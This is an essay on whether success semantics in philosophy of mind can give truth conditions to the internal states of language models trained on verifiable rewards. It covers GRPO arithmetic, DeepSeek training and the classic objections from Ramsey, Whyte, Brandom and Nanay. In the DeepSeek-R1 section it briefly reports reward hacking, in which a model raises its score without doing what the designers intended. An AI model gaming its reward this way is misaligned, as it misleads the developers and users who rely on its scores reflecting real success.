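# Success semantics and verifiable rewards: can rewarded outcomes give an AI system's beliefs their truth conditions?

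## What is the question, and how are these systems trained?

Success semantics is the theory in philosophy of mind that a belief is true under whatever condition makes the actions it prompts succeed. Philosophers developed it for people and animals, well before language models existed. Developers now train these models partly by checking outcomes. A program tests whether the model's code runs correctly or its sum is right, and training strengthens whatever led to a pass. This resembles the theory closely enough to raise the question of whether such outcomes can give an AI system's internal states truth conditions that training on text leaves open.

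### Belief, desire and success

A woman going out into the rain wants her umbrella and believes it is in the hall cupboard, so she opens the cupboard. Her belief has a content, which is what a mental or internal state is about, or represents as being the case. It also has a truth condition, which is the way the world must be for the belief to be true. In this case, the umbrella must be in the cupboard. Her desire has a satisfaction condition instead, since desires are neither true nor false. A satisfaction condition is the way the world must be for a desire to be fulfilled, and hers is that she has the umbrella in her hand. Neither state alone explains why she opens the cupboard. If she had the same belief but didn't want an umbrella, she would walk past.

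Suppose someone wants her umbrella and opens the cupboard because she believes it is there. She gets the umbrella if it is there, and fails if she left it in the car. Success semantics identifies the belief's truth condition with the circumstances in which the action would fulfil the desire. This definition does not mention the belief's truth, so it appeals to anyone who wants to explain content without presupposing it. The desire's own content still needs explaining, however, and this causes trouble. The theory goes back to the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey in the 1920s. It relies on what philosophers call Ramsey's principle, the claim that a belief's truth guarantees the success of actions based on it, whatever desire prompts them.

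Suppose a language model is in her place. A user asks for the capital of Australia, and some pattern of activity inside the network leads the model to write "Canberra". On one account, the pattern represents a certain city as the capital, and is true if that city is the capital. On a rival account, it only marks the word "Canberra" as a likely continuation of the question. If everything a theory of content appeals to fits both accounts, the theory leaves the pattern's content indeterminate. But suppose a program had compared thousands of the model's answers with the correct ones, and training had strengthened the patterns behind the correct answers. The question is whether that history favours the first account, and if so, for which states and how firmly.

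It is not obvious that a language model has beliefs for the theory to explain. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, observes that if people produced outputs like a language model's, we would assume they wanted to give cooperative responses and believed that their words did so, and asks whether the same goes for the models. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, survey positions that range from treating all talk of models' beliefs and desires as a category error to taking it literally. On cautious views in between, the models have internal representations that may fall short of beliefs. Here "belief" can mean an internal state that guides a model's output roughly as a belief guides a person's action. The word implies nothing about consciousness.

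No published work appears to apply success semantics by name to language models trained on outcomes. The closest related work is Williams (2025), *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, which argues that a model's training history determines what counts as success for it. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière defend a related view, that a state represents something in the world only if training selected it for carrying information that helped the system succeed.

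### What text prediction scores

Training has two main stages. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token of text, a token being a word or a piece of one. The network reads a stretch of text and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then looks up the token that did come next and computes a loss:

loss = −log (probability that the model gave to the actual next token)

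An optimisation algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the numerical strengths of its connections, to lower the loss, and repeats this over a large body of text. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its *DeepSeek-V4* models (2026) on more than 32 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and long documents.

Suppose one of those web pages contains the sentence "The capital of Australia is Sydney". A model that gave "Sydney" a probability of 0.1 at that point has a loss of 2.30 (using natural logarithms), while a model that gave it 0.9 has a loss of 0.11. The second model does better, even though the sentence is false, because the loss measures only agreement with the text. Probable continuations still tend to be true, but only because the people who wrote the pages are usually right.

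Williams illustrates the gap between truth and successful prediction by supposing that Warsaw is no longer the capital of Poland but the statistics of human writing stay the same. "Warsaw" would then be a wrong answer about Poland but still a successful prediction. He argues that when the most likely continuation is false, pretraining does not register the falsehood, and so does not select against the disposition to produce it.

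The loss has no term that distinguishes a true sentence from an equally predictable false one, but this does not settle what a network does to keep the loss low. Millière and Buckner call the inference from "the model learned by predicting tokens" to "all it does is predict tokens" the "redescription fallacy". A network might keep track of which city is the capital in order to predict text about capitals, and some philosophers hold that text alone can therefore give the network's states content about the world.

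This stage produces a base model, which is a language model that has been pretrained but has not yet had any reward training. It continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions.

### One step of training on checked answers

Reinforcement learning uses trial and reward to adjust a policy, the mapping from situations to actions. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies these terms to a language model. The situation is the text so far, the action is the choice of the next token, and the new situation is the old text with that token added. A verifier is the program or procedure that checks an output and returns the reward. When the model emits the token that closes its response, the verifier returns 1 if the response contains a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Every earlier token receives no reward. The average reward is therefore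 the probability that the model gets the answer right.

A reward of this sort is a verifiable reward, meaning that it is set by an automatic check of the outcome and not by a person's or model's preference. The usual method for updating a model's weights with such rewards is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which scores each of the model's attempts at a question against its other attempts. An older method, PPO, needs a second network to estimate how well the model is doing. GRPO doesn't need this network, which roughly halves the memory and computation used in training, according to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026).

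One step goes as follows. The training program picks a question, say a mathematics problem with a known answer, and has the model answer it eight times. The model samples its tokens at random from its own probabilities, so the eight responses differ. The verifier finds two of them correct, and the rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0. The program then computes an advantage for each response:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

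The mean reward is 2/8, or 0.25. Each correct response scores 0.75 above the mean and each wrong one 0.25 below it, so the variance is (2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²) / 8 = 0.1875, and the standard deviation is the square root of that, 0.433. A correct response gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, about 1.73, and a wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433, about −0.58. The program then changes the weights to make the two correct responses more probable and the six wrong ones less probable. To keep the change small, it caps how much any single response can contribute and penalises drift away from a reference copy of the model. *ToolPRMBench* (2026) describes a set-up like this, with eight completions per prompt and a reward of 1.0 or 0.0.

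A correct response's advantage also depends on how the model's other attempts turned out. If only one of the eight responses had been correct, its advantage would have been 2.65. If six had been correct, each of those six would have had an advantage of 0.58. If all eight had been correct, every reward would have equalled the mean, and the correctness of the answers would not have changed the weights. Anyone who wants to use reward in a theory of content therefore has to choose between the verifier's 1 or 0, which looks like a plain record of success or failure, and the advantage, which is what reinforces behaviour.

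GRPO also assigns credit very coarsely. In the formula that DeepSeek published, one advantage multiplies the change in probability of an entire response. If a response contains a false intermediate step but still reaches the right answer, the false step is reinforced as much as the sound ones. This problem gets worse as tasks get longer. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Rewarding Beliefs, Not Actions* that in long interactive tasks, delayed rewards obscure what each intermediate decision contributed. They address this by having the agent keep an explicit summary of its situation. "Belief" in their title refers to that summary and is unrelated to Ramsey's theory.

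### Four kinds of outcome

Four kinds of outcome reward come up again and again in this kind of training, and the verifier inspects something different in each.

- For code tests, the verifier runs the program that the model wrote on a set of test cases and compares the results with the expected ones. It inspects the program's behaviour on those inputs and no others.
- For mathematical answers, the model puts its final answer in an agreed place, such as a box, and the verifier compares it with a stored answer. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, describe this as checking a single "dot", since the reasoning before the answer goes unexamined.
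- For tool calls, the model writes a short block of text that names a tool, such as a search engine, and supplies values for its parameters. A verifier can inspect the call itself, by comparing the tool's name and the values with those of a correct call or by confirming that the call ran. It can also ignore the call and score only the answer that the model gives after reading what the tool returned.
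- For completed tasks, the verifier inspects the end product of many steps. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) the task was to plan a journey with up to 60 tool calls, and the reward came from checking the finished plan against hard constraints and constraints of common sense.

The travel planner's task counted as "completed" although nobody took the trip, because the verifier examined only a written plan. Before that check, another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, converted the plan into a structured format that a program could read. An automatic check may therefore contain a learned model. In all four cases, the check may also measure only a proxy for what the designers want, as passing the tests is a proxy for correct code.

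When rewards are based on human preference instead, people compare or rate a model's responses, and a second network learns to predict their judgements. Its predictions serve as the reward, so a response can earn reward because people would tend to prefer it, whether or not it would pass a test of correctness.

### From DeepSeek-R1 to current practice

The best-known early case is DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company trained a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, directly with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, skipping the usual intermediate stage in which a model imitates worked examples. Training ran for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 responses per question. Over that time the model, which DeepSeek named R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, counting one attempt per problem. No reward depended on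 whether the reasoning was sound. The reward scheme gave equal weight to accuracy and format, and the format reward was chiefly for enclosing the reasoning between the right tags. So even in this relatively pure case, some of what training reinforced had no bearing on whether an answer was true.

R1, DeepSeek's general-use model, was trained with both kinds of reward. Rule-based checks scored mathematics, code and logic, while preference models scored helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because it had found that using them for more steps could lead to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the designers intended. Many others copied the work. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) quotes a researcher's view that almost all reinforcement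 learning on language models that year might have drawn on R1 in some way.

By 2026 the procedure had more parts. For *DeepSeek-V4*, the company first trained separate specialist models for different domains, each by fine-tuning and then by GRPO. Simple rule-based verifiers or test cases suffice for tasks that are easy to check. For harder cases, the model itself grades responses against written rubrics, and reinforcement learning also trains it to grade. The company then merged the specialists by distillation, training a single model to reproduce their behaviour. This step replaced the mixed round of reinforcement learning used for the previous model. The checks therefore shaped the released model mainly through the specialists. A theory that ties content to rewarded success has to explain whether a state can inherit its truth condition from another model's successes.

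## How can successful action give a belief its truth condition?

### Ramsey's chicken

In his half of the symposium *Facts and Propositions* (Ramsey and Moore, 1927), Frank Ramsey described a chicken that avoids a certain kind of caterpillar because eating them made it ill. He observed that we can say the chicken believes the caterpillars are poisonous and mean only that it avoids them because of its bad experiences. He suggested that this behaviour counts as a belief about poison in particular because avoiding the caterpillars is useful if, and only if, they really are poisonous. If they are, the chicken escapes another illness, and if they are harmless, it misses a meal. More generally, for any condition p, actions that are useful exactly when p holds might count as a belief that p, and this belief is true if p.

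Ramsey needed an account of what gives a belief its truth condition because he thought that truth itself required very little explanation. On his view, "It is true that Caesar was murdered" means no more than that Caesar was murdered. The hard part is to explain what makes a judgement a judgement that Caesar was murdered, and once we have explained that, we know what would make it true. Success semantics also separates these two tasks. In *Ramsey's Principle Re-Situated*, Dokic and Engel (2004) stress that Ramsey's principle concerns which truth condition a belief has and does not define truth.

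Ramsey gave the chicken only one paragraph. He preferred to discuss beliefs "expressed in words, or possibly images or other symbols", and for these he took it for granted that names mean objects. Nanay (2012), in *Success semantics*, reads him as claiming explicitly that his account of the chicken's belief should not extend to beliefs in words. But in 1927 Ramsey wrote only that he did not wish to discuss the chicken's kind of belief, and he gave no argument that the account would fail for other kinds. A few pages later he even wrote that beliefs expressed in words are important for their causes and "more especially their effects". Rumfitt (2014), in *Truth and Meaning*, reports that in *On Truth*, a book drafted between 1927 and 1929, Ramsey explained what a person believes by how that person would behave. How far the account extends to beliefs in words matters for language models, since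 their answers consist of words.

### Whyte's principle

In 1990, the philosopher J. T. Whyte turned Ramsey's paragraph into a general theory. As Nanay quotes him, a belief's truth condition is "that which guarantees the fulfilment of any desire by the ..." that the belief and that desire would together cause.

For Ramsey, the chicken's avoidance of the caterpillars was itself the belief, whereas Whyte's beliefs are states that cause actions. Whyte also replaced usefulness with the fulfilment of a desire. An example in Papineau's *Philosophical Naturalism* (1993) shows why that is an improvement. Natural selection may have inclined people going into battle to believe that they will not be injured, because those who believe it do not flinch. The belief can then be useful even when it is false. But if a soldier's strongest desire is to stay uninjured, going into battle fulfils that desire only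 if he comes through uninjured, and so only if his belief is true.

The largest change is that Whyte's principle covers all beliefs. *Success Semantics* (Shojaeenejad 2017) traces this to the question Whyte began with, which was why it matters whether our beliefs are true. Whyte answered that true beliefs make our actions succeed, and this reason applies as much to beliefs about train times as to beliefs about caterpillars. One objection is that only beliefs about means to ends, such as "opening the car will get me my umbrella", bear directly on action. Papineau replies that people usually infer such beliefs from others, in this case perhaps "my umbrella is in the car" and "the car is unlocked". If those are true and the inference is valid, the means-end belief is true too and the action succeeds. The link between truth and success therefore extends to beliefs of any form.

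The theory even applies to some beliefs that nobody could successfully act on, such as the belief that there are no agents. Papineau derives the truth conditions of these beliefs from the concepts that make them up. The concept of an agent also occurs in beliefs that can guide action, and what it contributes to their truth conditions determines what it contributes here. Whyte has a similar rule for reference, the relation between a word or internal state and the thing it picks out. If a particular bakery is the only thing common to the truth conditions of all the beliefs that contain a certain concept, the concept refers to that bakery. The theory therefore starts with the truth conditions of whole beliefs and uses them to work out what each concept contributes.

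The extension risks making the theory circular. People often draw invalid conclusions from true beliefs, and their actions may then fail. The principle therefore has to be restricted to actions *validly* based on a belief. But an inference is valid if it preserves truth, and the theory was supposed to explain truth conditions. Papineau responds by explaining truth and validity together, in terms of the biological purposes of the whole system that forms beliefs and chooses actions.

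### Why "any desire"?

Suppose the woman from the earlier example only ever wants to stay dry, and she believes that her umbrella is in the car. Going to the car fulfils her desire if the umbrella is there, but also if the umbrella is missing and there is a raincoat on the back seat. Judged by this desire alone, her belief would be true in either case, so its truth condition would be that the car contains something to keep the rain off.

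On another occasion, she wants to return the umbrella to the friend who lent it. The same belief leads her to the same car, but this time the raincoat is no use. She is guaranteed to get what she wants on both occasions only if the umbrella is there. As Dokic and Engel explain, the results of acting on a belief change with the desire, and the belief's truth condition is the condition in the world that guarantees success whatever the desire. The more varied an agent's desires, the more precisely her successes can fix what she believes.

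*Whyte on Desire Fulfilment Conditions* takes "guarantees" to mean being sufficient for the desire's fulfilment, which is surely the intended meaning. But too many conditions are sufficient. If the umbrella's being in the car suffices for success, so does its being in the car on a Tuesday, and nobody would take the day of the week to be part of what she believes. The truth condition has to be the weakest sufficient condition, the one that holds in every situation where success is assured and in no others. This brings back Ramsey's "if, and only if", which Papineau also uses in his final formulation.

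Ramsey's principle applies only to full beliefs. Someone who gives rain an even chance may cancel a picnic, and no fact about tomorrow's weather guarantees that cancelling was the right choice. Dokic and Engel do not regard this as a gap in the theory, because they argue that a belief must have a content before anyone can say how strongly a person holds it, and that this content comes from the actions the person would take if she held the belief fully.

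### Several beliefs behind one action

So far the woman has acted on one belief at a time, but people rarely do. To fetch her umbrella from the car, she also needs a belief about where the car is. Suppose the car is always either in the street or in the garage. Let B be her belief that the umbrella is in the car. On Monday she also has belief C, that the car is in the street. On Tuesday she instead has belief C*, that the car is not in the street. Let p be the condition that the umbrella is in the car, and q the condition that the car is in the street.

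| Beliefs | What she does | When she gets the umbrella |
|---|---|---|
| B and C | Goes to the street | p and q |
| B and C* | Goes to the garage | p and not-q |

Neither success condition is the truth condition of B, since each depends partly on where the car is. But both include p, that the umbrella is in the car. No situation satisfies both conditions, because the car cannot be in two places, so the idea is to find the condition that holds in every situation where one action or the other succeeds, and in no others. That condition is p, because "(p and q) or (p and not-q)" is logically equivalent to p.

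As Shojaeenejad explains it, Whyte first takes the entire set of beliefs behind an action and defines its truth condition as the condition that guarantees the action's success. The truth condition of a single belief is then whatever is common to the success conditions of every possible set that includes it. Shojaeenejad's example is the belief that a nearby shop is a bakery. If he wants bread, he combines this belief with others about opening hours and prices, and he walks to the shop and buys a loaf. If he wants a recipe for bread, he combines it with the belief that his friend works there, and he phones the friend. Both actions require the shop to be a bakery, though the other conditions for their success differ.

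The umbrella calculation gave the right answer partly because C and C* were well chosen. Suppose that instead of C* she believed that the car is in the street and unlocked, so she went out without her key. She would then succeed only if p and q held and the car was unlocked. Both success conditions would require the car to be in the street, so the common condition would be "p and q", which includes more than B's truth condition should. Whyte's requirement that we consider *every* possible set of beliefs is meant to prevent this. But the sets must differ enough in what they are about, and we can't check that without knowing the contents of the other beliefs.

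A second difficulty is how to divide a success condition among the beliefs that share it. The table would look the same if B were true in all situations, C were true when the umbrella is in the car and the car is in the street, and C* were true when the umbrella is in the car and the car is in the garage. This odd assignment puts all the information in B's partners, C and C*, but the two success conditions cannot rule it out, because B and its partner jointly have the right truth condition on each day.

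What C does on other occasions can rule it out. When the woman wants to drive to work, C sends her to the street, and she succeeds if the car is there, with or without an umbrella in it. So C has the truth condition q, and by the same reasoning C* has not-q. With those in hand, write b for the unknown truth condition of B. The table then gives two equations:

b and q = p and q

b and not-q = p and not-q

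The car is either in the street or not, so b is equivalent to "(b and q) or (b and not-q)". The two equations make this equivalent to "(p and q) or (p and not-q)", which is equivalent to p. So B can have only one truth condition once its partners have theirs.

But the partner beliefs got their truth conditions from another action, the drive to work, which depended on further beliefs, such as that the car would start. Those beliefs need truth conditions too, so wherever we begin, we rely on beliefs whose contents we have not yet explained. Papineau therefore proposes to find the truth conditions of all an agent's beliefs together, as one solves simultaneous equations. Each equation is the requirement that a belief's truth condition guarantee success if the other beliefs involved are true. Nanay illustrates this with seven beliefs, where the first guides action with the second and third on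 one occasion, with the fourth and fifth on another, and with the sixth and seventh on a third.

In 1988, D. H. Mellor suggested a shortcut: look only at cases where a single belief produces an action without help from other beliefs. Papineau objects that only means-end beliefs can do this, so the shortcut would leave most beliefs without truth conditions. His objection seems right, because the belief that the umbrella is in the car doesn't lead anyone to act until it combines with some belief about how to get to the car.

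### Is there only one solution?

Simultaneous equations can have many solutions, and the method does not guarantee that an agent's behaviour will supply enough equations to leave only one. If the woman never acted on C except together with B, the odd assignment that made B trivial would still fit her behaviour. The result therefore depends on how freely her beliefs recombine. Shojaeenejad counts this dependence in the theory's favour because it explains why tree rings do not represent anything in the sense that allows for error. They carry information about a tree's age but never combine with varied beliefs and desires.

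If the contents of an agent's desires are also unknown, even very flexible behaviour doesn't settle the truth conditions of her beliefs. One could try to explain the desires' contents with a matching principle, on which a desire's satisfaction condition is whatever would result from acting on it if the beliefs involved were true. But this principle and the one for beliefs amount to the same claim, that actions based on true beliefs fulfil the desires behind them, and many different assignments of contents are consistent with it. Papineau compares this to solving a single equation with two unknowns.

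He shows this by swapping what the states refer to. Suppose the woman believes that opening the car boot will reveal her umbrella, and wants to see her umbrella. Now reinterpret both states as being about her scarf. If the reinterpreted belief is true, opening the boot will reveal the scarf and fulfil the reinterpreted desire, so Ramsey's principle still holds. This works for any names and predicates, provided we make the same swap in beliefs and desires. If she found only a scarf, she would go on looking, but treating this as a sign that her desire is unfulfilled requires a further theory of what desires are for. Papineau appeals here to biological purposes, while Whyte appeals to the outcome that makes a desire go away and reinforces the behaviour that led to that outcome. Without some such addition, success leaves content indeterminate. In a trained model, the obvious candidate for the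 addition is the reward.

Success semantics also cannot separate two descriptions of exactly the same situations, because it identifies a truth condition by the situations in which actions succeed. Any situation in which a glass contains water is one in which it contains H₂O, yet a person can believe that it contains water and doubt that it contains H₂O. Shojaeenejad accepts this limit and uses success semantics to supply truth conditions, and a second theory, based on the inferences a thinker is inclined to draw, to explain the difference between thinking of something as water and thinking of it as H₂O.

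### What the theory offers

If something does fix the contents of desires, the theory presupposes no content, only facts about what states tend to cause and which outcomes would follow in which circumstances. Ramsey had reason to want such a theory because in *On Truth* he defined a true belief as a belief that p, where p is the case. As Rumfitt points out, this definition would be circular if "a belief that p" had to be explained in terms of truth, and Ramsey avoids this by appealing to behaviour instead.

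Success semantics also does not require a belief to resemble what it is about in the way a map resembles a coastline. The brain activity that sends the woman to her car can have any pattern, provided that it has the right effects. Nor does the theory require causal contact between the believer and what the belief is about. Tomorrow's rain cannot have affected a farmer who believes that it will rain tomorrow, but it can determine whether her plans succeed. This makes the theory attractive for language models, whose internal states do not look like Canberra and whose only contact with the city is through text.

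Success semantics also allows for error, which is hard to explain on theories on which a state is about whatever reliably causes it. Shojaeenejad describes someone who sees a cat on a dark night and takes it for a dog. If cats in the dark reliably produce the same state as dogs do, a simple causal theory implies that the state is about dogs or cats in the dark, so the person has made no mistake. On success semantics, we look instead at what the state leads him to do. He wants to give the animal something it will like, so he puts out dog food, which would work if the animal were a dog. His belief is therefore that it is a dog, and the belief is false.

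Later work has moved the theory back towards language. As Rumfitt notes, Mellor argued in 2012 that dispositions to act also fix the contents of declarative utterances, which is close to the topic Ramsey had set aside in 1927.

### Present dispositions and past functions

Some theories related to success semantics derive a state's content from its function, meaning what evolution or training selected it to do. *Representational Content and the Keys to Success* groups the theories of Ramsey and of Ruth Millikan, a leading defender of the functional approach, as "success-linked", since both tie content to successful behaviour by definition. These theories differ over which successes count. Dokic and Engel report that, for Millikan, content depends on the conditions in which a system performs the function for which it or its ancestors were selected, whereas for Whyte it depends on what the agent's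 states would cause now. Papineau combines the approaches by arguing that the biological purpose of beliefs is to fulfil desires. Dokic and Engel reply that an organism's history may explain how it came to have beliefs and desires, but does not help determine what those states are about.

The two approaches can disagree about language models. Two networks could have identical weights even if reward training produced one and a random number generator produced the other by accident. They would behave identically in every situation, so on Whyte's principle their states would have the same truth conditions, if they had any. On a purely functional theory, only the trained network's states would have content, because nothing selected the other's. Williams and Coelho Mollo and Millière hold functional views, so for them a history of rewarded answers is part of what gives a state its content. On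 Whyte's principle, rewards matter only through the dispositions they produce, and a model that had acquired the same dispositions from text alone would believe the same things.

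## Do the standard objections defeat success semantics?

Success semantics depends on a connection between true beliefs and successful actions, whether it appeals to an agent's present dispositions or to its history. But people often fail to get what they want despite having true beliefs, and sometimes get it despite having false ones. Critics have based several objections on such cases, and the most damaging concerns unforeseen obstacles.

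### False companion beliefs

Suppose the woman is right that her umbrella is in the car but wrong about where she parked. She goes to the garage, finds no car and gets wet, so her true belief about the umbrella did not guarantee success. The philosopher Simon Blackburn, whom Nanay quotes, points out that someone who has grasped a fact may still have "an indefinite amount of rubbish in her head, waiting to misdirect action".

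The usual reply is the method of simultaneous equations, which involves working out what would guarantee success if the companion beliefs were true. The wasted trip to the garage doesn't count against the theory's account of her belief about the umbrella, because one of her companion beliefs was false. González de Prado Salas (2018), in *Still Unsuccessful*, argues against success semantics but grants this reply and finds the method promising when the companion beliefs are finite in number and manageable.

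However much rubbish the woman has in her head, the reply works if her beliefs recombine freely, which the method needed anyway.

### Obstacles nobody thought of

Now suppose the umbrella is in the hall cupboard, as she believes, and her other beliefs are also true, but damp weather has swollen the cupboard door shut. She fails although none of her beliefs is false, so assuming that her other beliefs are true doesn't solve the problem. Robert Brandom raised this problem in *Unsuccessful Semantics* (1994). In a line that Dokic and Engel quote, he wrote that "ignorance is no less a threat than error" to the guarantee of success.

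A defender might answer that she did have a false belief, that the door would open. Perhaps she did, but someone might also have nailed the door shut, or the umbrella might have rusted to its hook. Brandom thinks that the list of such obstacles is endless, and that nobody has a separate belief about each one. Dokic and Engel quote a similar example from the philosopher John Perry. Someone who reaches for a glass of water will fail to drink if gravity is much weaker than usual, because the water will fly out of the glass. It seems unrealistic to think that everyone who drinks a glass of water has a belief about the strength of gravity.

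Whyte proposed a single extra belief, that nothing is in the way. This covers the swollen door, the nails and the weak gravity. If it and her other beliefs are true, she is certain to get the umbrella.

Brandom objected that this saves Ramsey's principle only by making it trivial. To see why, assign her belief about the umbrella an absurd truth condition, say that the moon is made of cheese. Let the added belief be that if her other belief is true, opening the cupboard will get her the umbrella. If both beliefs are true, she gets the umbrella. The same reasoning works for any condition p:

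p, and (if p, then the action succeeds), together entail that the action succeeds

The guarantee holds whatever her original belief is about, so it can't tell us what that belief is about.

The added belief also needs a truth condition, which the equations cannot easily supply. It is about one particular action and the beliefs behind it, so she has a different belief of this kind whenever she does something different. We therefore can't compare its effects across many actions, the way we can with her belief about the umbrella.

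Nanay presents Whyte with a dilemma. The added belief might be a state that people must be in before they will act. Whyte's reason for positing it was that nobody who expected an obstacle would bother to try. But this shows only that the woman must not believe that something is in the way, which doesn't require her to believe that nothing is. People also attempt things when they are unsure of succeeding. To try the cupboard, she needs at most to think that she has a chance, and she can be right about that and still fail. Alternatively, the added belief might be defined as whatever must be true for the action to succeed. Its truth then guarantees success, but only by definition.

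Whyte answered Brandom in 1997, but Nanay and González de Prado Salas both think Whyte misread the objection. According to González de Prado Salas, Whyte took Brandom to be discussing only the existence of the agent's beliefs, when Brandom was discussing their contents. But González de Prado Salas credits Whyte with noticing that the charge of triviality is too quick. Even if the principle is trivially true of each action on its own, we can learn something by comparing several actions that share a belief.

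This answer is right, provided that we keep Ramsey's "if, and only if". The woman can get her umbrella without the moon being made of cheese, so the absurd truth condition fails. Only conditions that are necessary for success can remain, and varied actions share fewer of these than similar ones do. The theory is therefore not empty. Nanay's dilemma still shows that people probably lack the belief that Whyte gave them, but comparing actions does not require that belief. The important question is whether the comparison can remove all the obstacles from the truth condition of an ordinary belief.

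### Can the obstacles be separated out?

González de Prado Salas argues that it can't, using a cook who believes that the water in a pot is boiling and puts fresh pasta in it. The pasta will cook properly only if the water is boiling and the pasta isn't rotten. To remove the condition about the pasta, we consider another action the same belief might cause, such as using the water to mark 100°C on a thermometer. Rotten pasta doesn't affect the marking. Salt does, because it raises the boiling point, but pasta cooks fine in salty water. So each action lets us exclude a condition that only the other depends on.

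Very low air pressure spoils both actions, because water then boils at a temperature too low for cooking and wrong for the thermometer. We could add a third action that low pressure does not affect, but someone might knock over the pot a second after the cook begins any of the three. González de Prado Salas imagines a wizard whose spell thwarts exactly the actions that the cook is disposed to base on the belief. However many actions we compare, they may still share some obstacle, and its absence will then be wrongly included in the belief's truth condition.

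The problem is worse for agents that can do little. Young children and animals may use a given representation for only a few actions, too few to remove even the common obstacles. Adults have limits too. González de Prado Salas points out that people in the eleventh century could have beliefs about chairs even though they couldn't imagine using one without gravity. We could include actions that an agent isn't disposed to perform, but then we would have to decide which ones to add, and different choices would give the belief different contents.

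Another approach is to compare the cook's actions with actions based on quite different beliefs, and subtract the conditions that all of them need, such as the presence of gravity. But some obstacles may affect only actions based on the belief about boiling water, so the absence of those obstacles would remain as a condition. The method can also remove too much. If the other actions also require water in the pot, it will remove that condition, even though the belief is partly about water.

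A truth condition that mentions a wizard would give the right verdict in most cases, but it isn't close enough, because it would make the belief that the water is boiling false whenever the wizard was at work, even if the water was boiling. Success semantics does better with beliefs such as "if I drink from this glass now, I will succeed", which really are false if anything prevents success. González de Prado Salas accepts that the success conditions of actions can fix the truth conditions of such beliefs, but he sees no way to get from there to the truth conditions of the belief that the glass contains water.

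### Four repairs

Dokic and Engel try to keep the guarantee by appealing to implicit beliefs. For them, a person implicitly believes something if she hasn't considered it but her experience would justify her in judging it true. They start with someone who knows by looking that it is raining. She is in a position to know that she isn't facing a screen with fake rain on it, even if the idea has never occurred to her. Likewise, they argue, someone who opens a cupboard is in a position to know that its door isn't stuck. On their view, she can have countless beliefs about obstacles without having to form them.

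González de Prado Salas replies that these beliefs exist only when the action succeeds. If the woman opens the cupboard, her experience justifies the judgement that the door isn't stuck. If she pulls and nothing moves, her experience doesn't justify that judgement and, if anything, justifies the opposite one. But Ramsey's principle requires a false belief in exactly this case, to explain why she failed. His reply is decisive because Dokic and Engel state that in their principle "doing" something implies succeeding at it.

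Dokic and Engel also suggest that people sometimes perceive what an object allows them to do. A thirsty person sees a glass as something she can drink from, and this perception is mistaken if someone has glued the glass to the table. Such a perception still exists when the action fails, so it avoids the objection to implicit beliefs. But it rules out all possible obstacles at once, as Whyte's added belief did, and does not solve the problem of the boiling water.

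A simpler repair is to claim only that truth guarantees success in normal conditions, which is roughly Perry's view. But it is hard to define "normal" without mentioning what the belief is about. González de Prado Salas observes that it can't mean "close to how things actually are", because doors do actually stick. Dokic and Engel describe a version that defines normal conditions by the environment to which an organism has adapted, but they reject it because they think Ramsey's principle needs no such restriction.

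Nanay gives up the guarantee and stops applying success semantics to most beliefs. His version covers only the states that immediately guide an action, such as the representation of an apple's position, size and weight that guides a hand towards it. He argues that these states are not beliefs, and cites a demonstration from science museums. Visitors put on goggles that shift everything to the left, and after several misses they learn to throw a ball into a basket. When they take the goggles off, they miss again and have to relearn the throw. Their beliefs about where the basket is stay the same while they relearn, so something other than these beliefs must be changing.

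For such states, Nanay claims only that correctness makes success more probable:

P(success, given that the state is correct) > P(success, given that it is incorrect)

Being right about an apple's position must make an agent more likely to grasp it, whatever else is going on in the agent's mind. This holds even if the apple might explode when touched. The principle doesn't need to mention the agent's other beliefs, because the state that represents the apple's position guides the hand directly. Obstacles no longer refute the principle, because it requires only a higher chance of success.

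González de Prado Salas objects that far too many conditions raise the probability of success. A frog in the northern hemisphere that shoots its tongue at a fly is more likely to catch it if the fly is also in the northern hemisphere, but nobody would say that the frog represents this. He adds that the fly's being slightly to the right of the point aimed at would also raise the probability, since a gust of wind might carry the tongue there, whereas a fly that isn't there could be anywhere in the universe. This second case is weaker than it looks, because Nanay considers the probabilities given that the agent performs the action, and a frog that shoots at a point has usually seen a fly there. If the fly isn't slightly to the right, it is probably where the frog is aiming, and the frog will probably catch it.

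Nanay could require the content to be the condition that raises the probability of success *most*, but this condition is often too specific. Suppose a frog can tell only that a fly is in one of three equally likely spots. It aims at the middle, and its tongue reaches the middle spot 60% of the time and each side spot 20% of the time. The frog's chance of catching the fly is (0.6 + 0.2 + 0.2) / 3, or about 33%, if the fly is in any of the three spots, and 60% if it is in the middle. So the frog would represent the fly as being in the middle, even though it can't tell which spot the fly is in. Its chance is better still if there is also no wind and no falling leaf, so the content would again include the absence of obstacles.

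Nanay's version therefore does not determine what even these simple states represent. It would also explain little about the content of beliefs about the world at large. Nanay accepts that the same representation would guide someone's hand whether she meant to slap Cary Grant or Archibald Leach, who were the same man, because it represents where his face is, not who he is. He leaves the content of ordinary beliefs to another theory.

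Blackburn also denies that truth guarantees success, but he keeps the wider ambition. He starts with the parts of beliefs. On his account, an element of a representation refers to a thing if, when actions based on representations containing that element succeed, they typically do so at least partly because of something about that thing. The woman's umbrella-concept refers to her umbrella because facts about the umbrella help explain why she gets what she wants. A stuck door is not a counterexample, because the account concerns only her successes.

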